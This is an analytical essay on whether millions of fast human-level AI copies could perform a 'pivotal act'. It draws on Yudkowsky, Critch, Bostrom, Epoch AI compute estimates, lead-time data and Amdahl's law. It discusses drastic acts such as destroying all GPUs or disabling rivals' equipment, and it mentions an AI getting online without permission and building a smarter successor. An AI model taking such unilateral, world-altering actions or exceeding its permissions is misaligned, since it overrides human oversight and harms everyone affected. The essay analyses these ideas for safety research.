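# Could Many Fast Human-Level AI Copies Carry Out a Pivotal Act Without Superhuman Intelligence?

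## What a pivotal act is and the three ways to surpass a human mind

In writing about AI risk, a pivotal act is a deliberate action that decisively improves humanity's prospects with AI, usually by preventing anyone from building a catastrophic system. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early proponent of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone. He and most others who use the term assume that a pivotal act requires an AI far smarter than any person. But unlike people, software can be copied by anyone with enough computers. Even if AI's intelligence levelled off near the human level, a project could run a great many copies of the same model at once, each thinking faster than a person. Whether such a workforce could carry out a pivotal act depends on what the act requires and on what "smarter than human" means.

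### The act and its deadline

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), reserves the term for "good events that upset the current gameboard", meaning events that secure a win or make one drastically more likely. The entry uses the analogy of a deck of cards. Most of the cards are ordinary AI products, and a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game goes on as before. Curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis are not pivotal either.

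The definition is strict because almost any good deed can be called "relevant" to AI risk by some chain of reasoning. One such argument is that robotic cars put truckers out of work, unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. According to Arbital, the usual sign of a strained argument is that the deed only adds to a big pool of helpful things with many other inputs. This standard is hard for AI copies to meet. A million extra researchers writing alignment papers would add a lot to the pool, but they would be pivotal only if they finished something that the rest of the world would not have finished in time.

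In *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant would rather drop the term "pivotal act", arguing that it artificially divides the range of possible actions and encourages heroics, which are usually not how people make complex systems safer. That may well be right in general, but the case for heroics here depends on a deadline.

Yudkowsky set out the deadline in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general competence of a human mind. He wrote that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. His reason is that GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI models, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so progressively weaker actors can reach this threshold with a smaller share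 of the world's computing power. He argued that if all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. A careful project that builds only a weak, harmless system wouldn't help either, because someone less careful would build a dangerous one a few months later. The two-year figure is a guess that the essay doesn't derive, and other passages use six months, one year or three years.

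The first project therefore has to use its AI for "some single very large thing". Yudkowsky's stock example is "burn all GPUs", in which nanomachines, machines on the scale of molecules, find and burn every such chip in the world. He chose it because it is blunt, and he does not advocate it. He thinks every real candidate is too far outside respectable opinion to propose, so he offers this one as a "mild overestimate" of the power a real one would need. The example can be used to test any plan to build a safe AI. An AI that could not do something as big as burning all the GPUs would not stop the next project, and an AI that could do it would be hard to align.

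Yudkowsky then challenges readers to name a "pivotal weak act". An AI would have to be able to do it while still too weak to be dangerous, it would have to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and it would have to be something people can't do today without the AI. His own answer is that no act meets all three conditions. He calls an AI that meets the first "passively safe", like a sponge, which has no ability to do harm, and unlike a nuclear core, which stays safe only while somebody actively maintains the right design properties. He adds that developers can let an AI fail an easily repeated task a million times until it learns, but they can't let it fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, because other people would notice.

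Many fast copies of a human-level AI fit awkwardly into this challenge. One copy might be about as dangerous as one clever person, but a million running at high speed are hardly weak or passively safe. Yet they also lack what Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act requires, a cognitive system that can figure out what people cannot. He argues for this partly on the grounds that humans would otherwise have done the act already. So for copies, the condition that matters is the last one, and the question is whether there are decisive acts that people cannot do now because they lack labor and time rather than ideas.

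Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, shares the aim but objects to a single actor pursuing it alone. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he argued that a laboratory that even plans to shut down its rivals by force does harm long before it acts, because the rivals race harder and start to fear for their own safety. He wants the laboratory to demonstrate its surprising capabilities to influential, neutral outsiders, who can then help to regulate. His alternative is a pivotal outcome, reached through a pivotal process in which many institutions each carry out a part. One of his examples combines a far more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters that disable any equipment running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounds gentler only as long as Critch leaves vague who runs the emitters and what happens to countries that refuse them.

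### Faster, more, or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, distinguished three ways a mind could surpass ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, illustrates them with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Bostrom's definition of a speed superintelligence, which "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". His example is a computer emulation of a human brain that runs at ten thousand times the normal rate. It could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, because five hours at that rate equal nearly six years of thought at normal speed. The outside world would seem almost motionless to it.

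A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many general domains. Bostrom imagines a planet with our present means of communication and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Einstein's calibre, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader doubted that the number of geniuses grows in proportion to population. The reader argued that Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people in 1700, and that the enormous growth of science since then has not produced proportionally more Newtons. Others answered that the early scientists took the easy discoveries. Both explanations fit the record, so we can't infer much from history about what an extra million minds would yield.

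Quality superintelligence is the hardest of the three to picture. Bostrom defines it as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter", and he explains it by comparing humans with other animals. Chimpanzees that thought faster, or lived in larger and better organised troops, would still lack complex language and long-term planning. A quality superintelligence would exceed us roughly as we exceed chimpanzees, with abilities that no human has and that we may not be able to name.

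Each form is good at different work, which Bostrom calls its direct reach. Speed helps most with long series of steps that must be done in order. Numbers help most with tasks that can be split into parts or that draw on many skills and points of view. In the reading guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Higher-quality minds may be able to solve problems whose parts are so interdependent that no number of ordinary minds could solve them piece by piece.

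A form's indirect reach is what it could eventually build. Bostrom thinks the three forms are equal in this respect, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two. This would be very good news for a project with many copies, since a large, fast workforce of human-level minds that could not carry out a pivotal act itself could eventually build a mind that could.

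A human-level ceiling is the assumption that no mind can reason much better than the best humans, though minds may be faster or more numerous. It rules out quality superintelligence by definition. It also blocks the indirect route, because the copies could not build a much better mind however long they worked. Speed and numbers can still increase each other, since a large workforce can design faster chips and fast minds can plan the data centres that house more copies. But a project under the ceiling has only speed, numbers and whatever tools minds of human quality can invent.

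The border between collective and quality superintelligence is a little blurry. Bostrom allows that a collective might become so tightly integrated that it turns into a single intellect, which would make it a quality superintelligence. A good research laboratory already solves problems that none of its members could solve alone, but nobody takes this as proof that the laboratory is a better kind of mind. Under the ceiling, copies may organise themselves much better than any laboratory, on the assumption that this never produces a better kind of reasoning.

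The ceiling also applies to everyone's AI, so it changes the danger as well as the remedy. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a dangerously capable AI is a system that gets onto the internet without permission and builds something smarter than itself. Under the ceiling, the second step cannot happen, or at least cannot go far beyond the best humans. A careless rival could deploy only what the leader has, a great many fast copies. It is less obvious that these could destroy the world than it is in Yudkowsky's scenario. A pivotal act is needed only if a large population of hostile or badly aimed copies would itself be a catastrophe. That seems plausible enough to take seriously, since people of ordinary ability have built terrible weapons.

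### Which humans?

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls the phrase "human level" problematic because it doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. At least three readings are in use, and they lead to very different workforces.

The lowest reading of "human-level" is the typical worker. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A thousand copies of such a system would be like a large office. The next reading is the leading expert. *Keep the Future Human* puts full AGI at or above top human capability, and a thousand copies at that level would be like a formidable research institute.

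The highest reading of "human-level" is the best human ever in every field at once, and it gives copies the best chance of carrying out a pivotal act. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that one person can master only a small part of human knowledge and cannot simply transfer skills to someone else, whereas a machine could in principle combine everyone's abilities. It concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. That conclusion is too strong here, because a mind can be broader than any human without reasoning more deeply than the best of them. Breadth still matters a lot, because a copy that knew as much virology as the best virologist and as much about chips as the best chip designer might notice connections that no person is in a position to notice.

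A group of AIs can also count as superintelligent when none of its members is superhuman. Genewein and colleagues place a system that performs at expert level across the board somewhere between AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI). To count as ASI, a system must beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. But a single ASI can consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so enough expert-level copies might qualify by their definition if they worked together well.

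Real systems in 2026 don't fit any of these readings neatly, and they already surpass people at some tasks. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Euronews' headline, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), is hardly an exaggeration. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Arbital had listed this feat among events that are not pivotal, and that still looks right, because the proof did nothing to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.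 Genewein and colleagues give more ordinary examples, such as AI that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and AI that found, validated and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

The human-level ceiling is already false as a claim about every task, but as a claim about general reasoning it is still a hypothesis, though not a popular one. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AIs. Yudkowsky rejects the idea outright, citing AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. The hypothesis is still useful because it separates how much an act depends on better minds from how much it depends on more of them. If speed and numbers were enough for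 some act, nobody would need to build a vastly smarter mind to perform it. Arbital treats a closely related question as the central one for AI of limited ability, namely which pivotal act would let its builders settle for a much safer machine.

A pivotal act can stall for lack of insight, labour, time or physical resources. Burning all the GPUs would require all four. Nobody knows how to build the nanomachines, so the project needs insight, meaning an idea that the solution depends on and that a competent mind is unlikely to produce in a single attempt. It needs labour to write the control software and trace the chips through a vast number of buildings. It takes time to think, and also to wait for a test to finish or an official to decide. The machines also need materials, energy and a laboratory that can make the first of them. More copies would most directly add labour, while faster copies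 would most directly shorten the thinking time. A better mind would help most with insight. No mind can supply physical resources by thinking alone, though a clever enough design may need fewer of them.

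## How many copies could run, how fast, and how long a lead lasts

A project that has just trained a human-level AI already has most of the hardware it needs to run a great many copies, because it can divide the training chips among them once training ends. Developers train a model by passing an enormous amount of text and practice problems through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Running a copy requires processing only what that copy reads and writes. Models process text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of a word. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, and running takes about two. The computation used to train a model on trillions of tokens could therefore generate about three times as many, vastly more than one person could think in a lifetime.

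### From one training run to a population

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimates how many copies could run. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year.

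The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If the hardware took a year to do 10³⁰ training operations, it could run about 300 million copies. If it took only three months, it must be four times as powerful and could run more than a billion.

Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing power future AI would need, partly from the computing power of the brain. Karnofsky assumes that the AI arrives around 2036 as a single system from one huge training run, and that it can do whatever a person could do working remotely. He also assumes that running it takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and that training it takes ten times as much computation as the report's central estimate of what will be available in 2036. He divides the training figure by the running figure, so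 an error in either changes the answer by the same factor. With the report's central estimate for running the AI, the 300 million years would shrink to 30 million.

Training runs are still far below 10³⁰ operations. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projected 4 × 10²⁷ operations for the leading company's run ending in February 2026. Using the Cold Takes figure for compute per copy, that is enough to run about 1.3 million copies for a year.

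Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a similar figure in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the projected size of computing clusters in about 2027, but he doesn't show the calculation. In discussing the risks, he imagines a country of 50 million geniuses that takes ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. These geniuses outdo Nobel laureates in most fields, so they are at or above the human-level ceiling.

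In October 2025, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks computing trends in AI, published *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers on existing hardware, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. To get this number, they estimated that OpenAI's model GPT-5 could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day, then divided by the number of tokens a person gets through in a working day.

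The second number is much harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing by that gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 often needs far more tokens than a person would. METR, an organisation that tests AI, has timed people on a range of software tasks. GPT-5 typically spent between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers. The estimate of 7 million is a compromise between the two methods. It covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do at all, and GPT-5 was far from a full substitute for a human worker.

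Estimates based on the brain's computation give a lower number. Epoch AI calculates that if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's hardware could support only about 100,000 workers. With the Cold Takes figure of 10¹⁴, it could support about a million. Nobody knows the right figure for the brain, and a model might be much more or less efficient than a brain.

A project attempting a pivotal act could stop serving customers and use all its chips to run copies. The figure of 7 million assumes that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, including chips for research and training. If OpenAI had used them all to run copies, the same method would give about 25 million workers.

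The world's hardware sets a rough upper limit on the number of copies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens all of Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate if they ran only Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model about as capable as GPT-5. The total is 20 billion tokens per second if each request includes 8,000 tokens of context (the text the model has to take into account), but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of context. At 35 tokens per second for each copy, that means about 570 million copies with the shorter context and 14 million with the longer one. The lower number is more relevant because an agent in the middle of a long project needs a lot of context. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold each year but thinks demand is growing about tenfold, so a project that needed more than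 its own chips would have to outbid many other customers.

So millions of copies could plausibly run on 2026 hardware, and hundreds of millions are conceivable within a few years. Most of the uncertainty is about how much work each copy does, which depends partly on how fast it runs.

### Fewer fast copies or many slow ones

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. But one read can serve a batch of many copies. Larger batches produce more tokens in total but slow down each copy.

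In an idealised calculation for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, Epoch AI find that total output rises until about 870 requests run at once. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and each further request only slows the others. If the context grows from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, the turning point drops to 130 requests.

Dean estimated the trade-off between number of copies and speed for a model of 10 trillion weights running on 1,000 specialised chips of a kind he expected in 2027. Memory limits the number of copies. Each chip holds 17.8 terabytes, of which the weights take up 5. After other overheads, 11 remain for the copies' contexts, enough for 440 copies. The 1,000 chips could therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. To make the copies faster, he spreads the model over groups of ten chips, with each group serving only ten copies. The same chips could then run 1,000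 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each.

Each copy then runs 30 times as fast, but only 1/440 as many can run, so total output falls about fifteenfold. Whether the extra speed is worth the lost output depends on how much of the work must be done in sequence.

Dean's fast setting assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no delay. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, explains why that can't hold indefinitely. Adding chips shortens the time for reading weights, since each chip reads a smaller share. But the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer of the model, and this takes longer the more of them there are. In his simplified model, when the batch is small enough that arithmetic isn't the bottleneck, the time per token is

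time = 8 × L × h × (√N − 1) + M / (N × B)

where N is the number of chips, L the number of layers, h the delay of one hop between chips, M the size of the model in bytes, and B the rate at which one chip reads memory. The first term grows with N and the second shrinks, so for every model there is a best number of chips, even for a customer to whom money is no object.

Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights and 80 layers. If a single H100 chip could hold the model, reading the weights would take 42 milliseconds per token, which gives 24 tokens per second. With 26 chips, and a delay of one millionth of a second per hop between them, reading takes 1.6 milliseconds and communication takes 2.6. This gives the maximum speed, about 234 tokens per second. With 100 chips, reading takes only about 0.4 milliseconds, but communication takes nearly 6, and the speed falls to about 160 tokens per second.

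Erdil finds that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. Under a human-level ceiling, developers can no longer make their models reason better, but they can still make them smaller and put all their progress into cheaper and faster copies. Dean expected the best models to shrink from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027. By Erdil's rule, that alone would make each copy a little over twice as fast.

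Different hardware can also raise the limit. Cerebras makes chips the size of a silicon wafer, with the memory on the chip. According to Dean, one of them reads memory about 5,800 times as fast as an H100 but holds only half as much, 44 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights, which takes up about 500 gigabytes in a compressed format, would need a dozen of these wafers, which he estimates cost $2–3 million each. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol model generates up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed. In August OpenAI offered this only to a select group of paying customers and promised wider access as capacity grows.

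More modest speedups are easier to buy. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a mode that runs the same model at up to 2.5 times normal speed. Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, also 2.5 times as fast, and Willison (2026) noted that it cost six times the normal price. That price includes a profit margin that depends on what customers in a hurry will pay, so it doesn't show how much the extra speed costs to provide. Even so, a project with a fixed budget could run far fewer copies in fast mode than at normal speed.

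### From tokens to working years

In September 2026 OpenAI set a large group of agents, copies that can run code and message each other, to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they solved it in about 88 hours with approximately 130 billion output tokens. The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, which works out to about 13 million tokens per agent, or 41 per second. The speed is a rough average, since OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through and the agents presumably spent some of the time waiting for code to run.

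Converting this to human time requires an assumption about how many tokens equal an hour of human work. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens per second. At that pace, one person would need a little over 5,000 working years of 2,000 hours each to produce 130 billion tokens. The other two rates in the table are the ones Epoch AI used in its count of digital workers.

| What counts as an hour of human work | Tokens per hour | The run in working years | Speed of a copy at 41 tokens/s | Speed of a copy at 750 tokens/s |
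|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of speech | 12,000 | 5,400 | 12× human | 225× human |
| An hour of thinking in words | 30,000 | 2,200 | 5× human | 90× human |
| What GPT-5 spent on an hour-long software task | 100,000 to 1 million | 65 to 650 | 0.15× to 1.5× human | 2.7× to 27× human |

The same run comes to 5,000 years or 65 years, depending on the measure. The bottom row, which gives the lowest figure, best fits the idea of a workforce because it starts from finished tasks. By that measure, an agent at the average speed of the mathematics run is at most slightly faster than a person, and even the fastest commercial service runs at less than 30 times human speed. However, the rate comes from a 2025 model on software tasks, and newer models may well waste fewer tokens. It is probably a poor guide to mathematics, where a person might think about a problem for a week and write down one line.

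The choice of yardstick also decides whether copies are cheap. Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens of OpenAI's effort, which covered other problems too, would cost $15 million at the public price of the GPT-6 Astra model. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. This is $1,200 per working year by the pace of speech, and between $10,000 and $100,000 by the pace of software tasks. At the top of that range a copy costs about as much as an engineer. (OpenAI used an internal model, and nobody outside knows what it cost to run.)

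All of these figures measure how much thinking the agents do, not how useful it is. A token counts the same whether it belongs to the decisive step of a proof, a dead end, or a message repeating what another agent has already found. A weaker model could have produced 130 billion tokens on the same problem without making progress. In the same effort, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, so a famous result doesn't always need thousands of working years. The conversion from tokens to working time also varies by task. Epoch AI point out that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thoughts would take up. For a pivotal act, then, "five thousand working years" is a measure of how much thinking the project could do, but very weak evidence of what it could achieve.

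### What a lead is worth

Suppose the first project to reach human level is three months ahead of everyone else, and its copies think 30 times as fast as people. Each copy then has seven and a half years of thinking time before anyone catches up. At 10 times human speed, the low end of Amodei's range, it has two and a half years, and at 100 times, the high end, it has 25. Copies also don't sleep or take weekends, so seven and a half years around the clock amount to about 33 years of full-time human work.

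A million such copies would put in 33 million working years, but they would work in parallel, so no single line of thought could be longer than one copy's 33 working years. The estimate also depends on the assumed speed. If a copy works at between 0.15 and 1.5 times human speed, as in the bottom row of the table, a three-month lead gives it the equivalent of roughly two weeks to four and a half months at human speed.

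One way to estimate how long leads last is to measure how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones. Once an open-weight model matches the leader's, a rival needs only chips, not research talent or a training run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as each of the best open-weight models on a combined index of tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

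Epoch AI found a slightly longer average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of capabilities. The lag also varies by field. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, one of the fields that a project trying to shut down its rivals would care about most. At 30 times human speed, six and a half months would give each copy about sixteen years.

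By any of these measures, the lead is much shorter than the two years Yudkowsky allowed between the first actor able to destroy the world and the next five. The comparison is loose because Yudkowsky was counting from when an actor gains a dangerous ability, while Raschka was counting from a test score.

The true lead could be longer or shorter than the public one. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI's mathematics run used an internal model it called significantly more capable than its best public one, and a project planning a pivotal act would have strong reason to keep its model private. But rivals have private models too, and the nearest rival is probably another closed laboratory. After finishing its proof, OpenAI contacted Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and learned that they already had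 a solution to a closely related problem. At least in mathematics, the two companies seem to have been weeks apart at most.

Under the ceiling, the leader's models stop getting smarter and rivals catch up. From then on everybody's copies are equally good, and a stolen or downloaded model never goes out of date. The leader's remaining advantages are the number of its copies and the work they have already done. If intelligence could keep rising, a leader might instead stay three months ahead indefinitely and always have the better models.

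The leading developer's advantage in number of copies looks small. In Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The uncertainty is large enough that DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. If all five ran equally good models, OpenAI would have a little over a quarter of the copies. DeepMind could repeat the first 90 days of OpenAI's work in about 99 days, and the four rivals could do it in about 36 if they pooled their chips.

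The head start also fades. If two projects have equal hardware and one begins three months later, the leader has done twice as much work six months after it started, but only 25% more after fifteen months. If both projects' hardware grows 3.4-fold per year, the lead after fifteen months would be only 11%, because the early months make up a smaller share of the total work. A lead in the amount of thinking done does not stay useful for long, so the leader has to turn it into something that lasts, such as a finished defence, control of the chip supply, or an agreement that binds the others.

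A rival that catches up at the ceiling, however, still needs time before it can cause a catastrophe, because its copies are only as clever as people and have a lot of work to do first. The leader's window is its lead plus the time this work takes. If the work takes each copy two years of thinking at human speed, copies running at 30 times that speed will finish it in only 24 days. If they also have to build factories or grow pathogens, that may add much more time.

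## Steps that must come in order and work that can be divided

How much a million fast copies can do during a short lead depends on how much of the work they can divide. In sequential thinking, each step needs the result of the step before. A mathematician, for example, has to know a lemma before building on it. Other work can be shared among the copies, such as checking ten million lines of code for a known type of mistake. Most projects contain both kinds, and even a small sequential part severely limits how much adding copies can help.

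### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes one worker a year, and a fraction s of that year is sequential. A team of N workers still needs s years for the sequential part. They can share the rest, which then takes (1 − s)/N years. The project therefore finishes sooner by a factor of

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. If 5% of the project is sequential, 100 workers finish it about 17 times as fast as one. A million workers finish it just under 20 times as fast, and 20 is the limit however many are added. Making every copy 30 times faster shortens both the sequential and the divisible parts, so a hundred copies at that speed would finish about 500 times as fast as one person, and a million would finish about 600 times as fast.

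This rule is known as Amdahl's law, after the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), he argued against linking many processors together. He estimated that about 40% of executed instructions were housekeeping, such as moving data around, and that this work was probably sequential. Even if engineers cut the housekeeping to a half or a third of that amount, it would limit a machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is "wasted unless it is accompanied by achievements in sequential processing rates" of nearly the same size.

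Two decades later, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported that three physics programs at Sandia National Laboratories achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of their work was sequential, which by Amdahl's formula should have limited the speedups to between 110 and 200. They exceeded that limit because the researchers had made the problems bigger. People with a more powerful computer usually run a more detailed simulation in the same time rather than the same simulation faster, and the sequential part, such as loading the program, hardly grows. By Gustafson's reckoning, a million workers who spend 5% of their time on sequential steps get through about 950,000 times as much as one worker would in the same period.

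So the same workforce can do the work of 20 workers or 950,000, depending on whether the job has a fixed size. Designing a new kind of machine is a fixed job with a deadline, and adding detail to the design won't finish it any sooner. Repairing the world's software is more like the Sandia simulations, because twice as many copies can repair roughly twice as many programs in a month.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who work with AI agents. Here the sequential part is whatever is new about the job, because a person has to think it through while the agents handle routine subtasks. Human-level copies would loosen this limit because they could do the new thinking themselves, and faster, but they would still have to work in order wherever one idea builds on another.

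### A formula for the time a project takes

Amdahl's law leaves out waiting time, which experiments, construction, shipping and human decisions impose and which faster thinking does not directly shorten. A simple formula covers all three kinds of time:

Time = S/v + P/(N × v) + W

S is the sequential thinking in years, P is the divisible work in person-years, N is the number of copies, v is their speed relative to a human's, and W is the waiting time in years. This simplified formula is good enough for comparing workforces but too crude for forecasting how long a real project would take.

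Take a project with 10 years of sequential thinking, 10,000 person-years of divisible work and 3 years of waiting.

| Workforce | Sequential thinking | Divisible work | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 10 years | 10 years | 3 years | 23 years |
| 1 million copies at human speed | 10 years | 4 days | 3 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 copies at 30× human speed | 4 months | 4 months | 3 years | 3.7 years |
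| 1 million copies at 30× human speed | 4 months | 3 hours | 3 years | 3.3 years |

Replacing a thousand people with a million copies at human speed saves ten years, but replacing those people with only a thousand copies at 30 times human speed saves more than nineteen. Expanding from a thousand fast copies to a million then saves another four months. Once N is large, speed matters more than numbers, and once the copies are also fast, the project's length depends almost entirely on the waiting time, W. The million fast copies spend 90% of the project waiting. Doubling their speed again would save two months, while cutting the waiting time by a third would save a year.

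The formula slightly overestimates the total time, for two reasons. It adds waiting time to thinking time, although copies can plan the next experiment while the last one is running. It is also based on human working hours, and copies that worked around the clock would finish the sequential part in about four weeks instead of four months. But neither correction brings the total below three years, far longer than any of the leads that Raschka and Epoch AI measured. A project with this much waiting could succeed only if its rivals needed about as long to do serious harm.

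The formula can also be used to compare fewer fast copies with many slow ones. In Dean's estimate, the same chips could run either 440,000 copies or 1,000 copies that are each 30 times as fast. If the slow copies think at human speed, they need just over ten years for all the thinking in the example, while the fast ones need eight months despite their much lower total output. The slow copies would finish first only if the project had more than about 31,000 person-years of divisible work for every year of sequential thinking.

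### Turning sequential work into divisible work

Copies can sometimes begin a step early by preparing for every possible result of the previous step. If each step has ten possible results, one copy works on the first step, ten on the second, a hundred on the third and so on. About 111,000 copies could cover six steps this way in the time of one, and the seventh step would need another million. A million copies would therefore speed up this kind of work about sixfold, and only when someone can list the possible results beforehand.

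Better tools can help more. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many improvements at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and argues that the tools available at any given time limit how many researchers a field can usefully employ. AI copies could build more of these tools, but that research also has steps that must be done in order.

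*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning has advanced through massive parallel computation, but that certain problems are inherently serial. If this is right, some projects have a minimum value of S that no reorganisation can lower.

The most ambitious way to divide thinking is factored cognition, which the research nonprofit Ought set out to test. One worker splits a hard question into smaller ones and passes them to others, who split them again, until each piece is small enough for someone who knows nothing about the rest. Workers then combine the answers to the smaller questions into answers to the larger ones. Suppose every question splits into ten, six times over, and each step takes a worker ten minutes. This produces a million questions at the smallest level and requires about a hundred working years of effort in total. With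 enough workers, the work could be finished in a little over two hours, because only thirteen steps must happen in order. If hard thinking could be divided like this, adding workers would help nearly as much as making each one faster.

In an experiment published in 2020, Ought divided the evaluation of arguments among participants. Its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether a single step of an argument was sound, without seeing the review or the other steps. The method caught some of the bad arguments, because an argument for a false claim often contained an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments only a few steps long.

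This is weak evidence against using factored cognition to organise copies, because the participants were people with little guidance who were allowed to see far less context than a copy can read in a few minutes. It is even weaker evidence in favour, because judging a finished argument about a film is much easier than splitting up a research problem, where the right way to divide the question may still be unknown.

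### Duplicated effort

Even when research can be divided easily, researchers often repeat each other's work. Two teams that do the same experiment usually learn little more than one would. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, represents this in his growth models with an exponent, usually written λ. New ideas arrive at a rate proportional to R^λ, where R is the amount of research effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of new ideas if λ is 1, but raises it only 41% if λ is 0.5. With λ at 0.5, a millionfold increase in researchers raises the rate a thousandfold.

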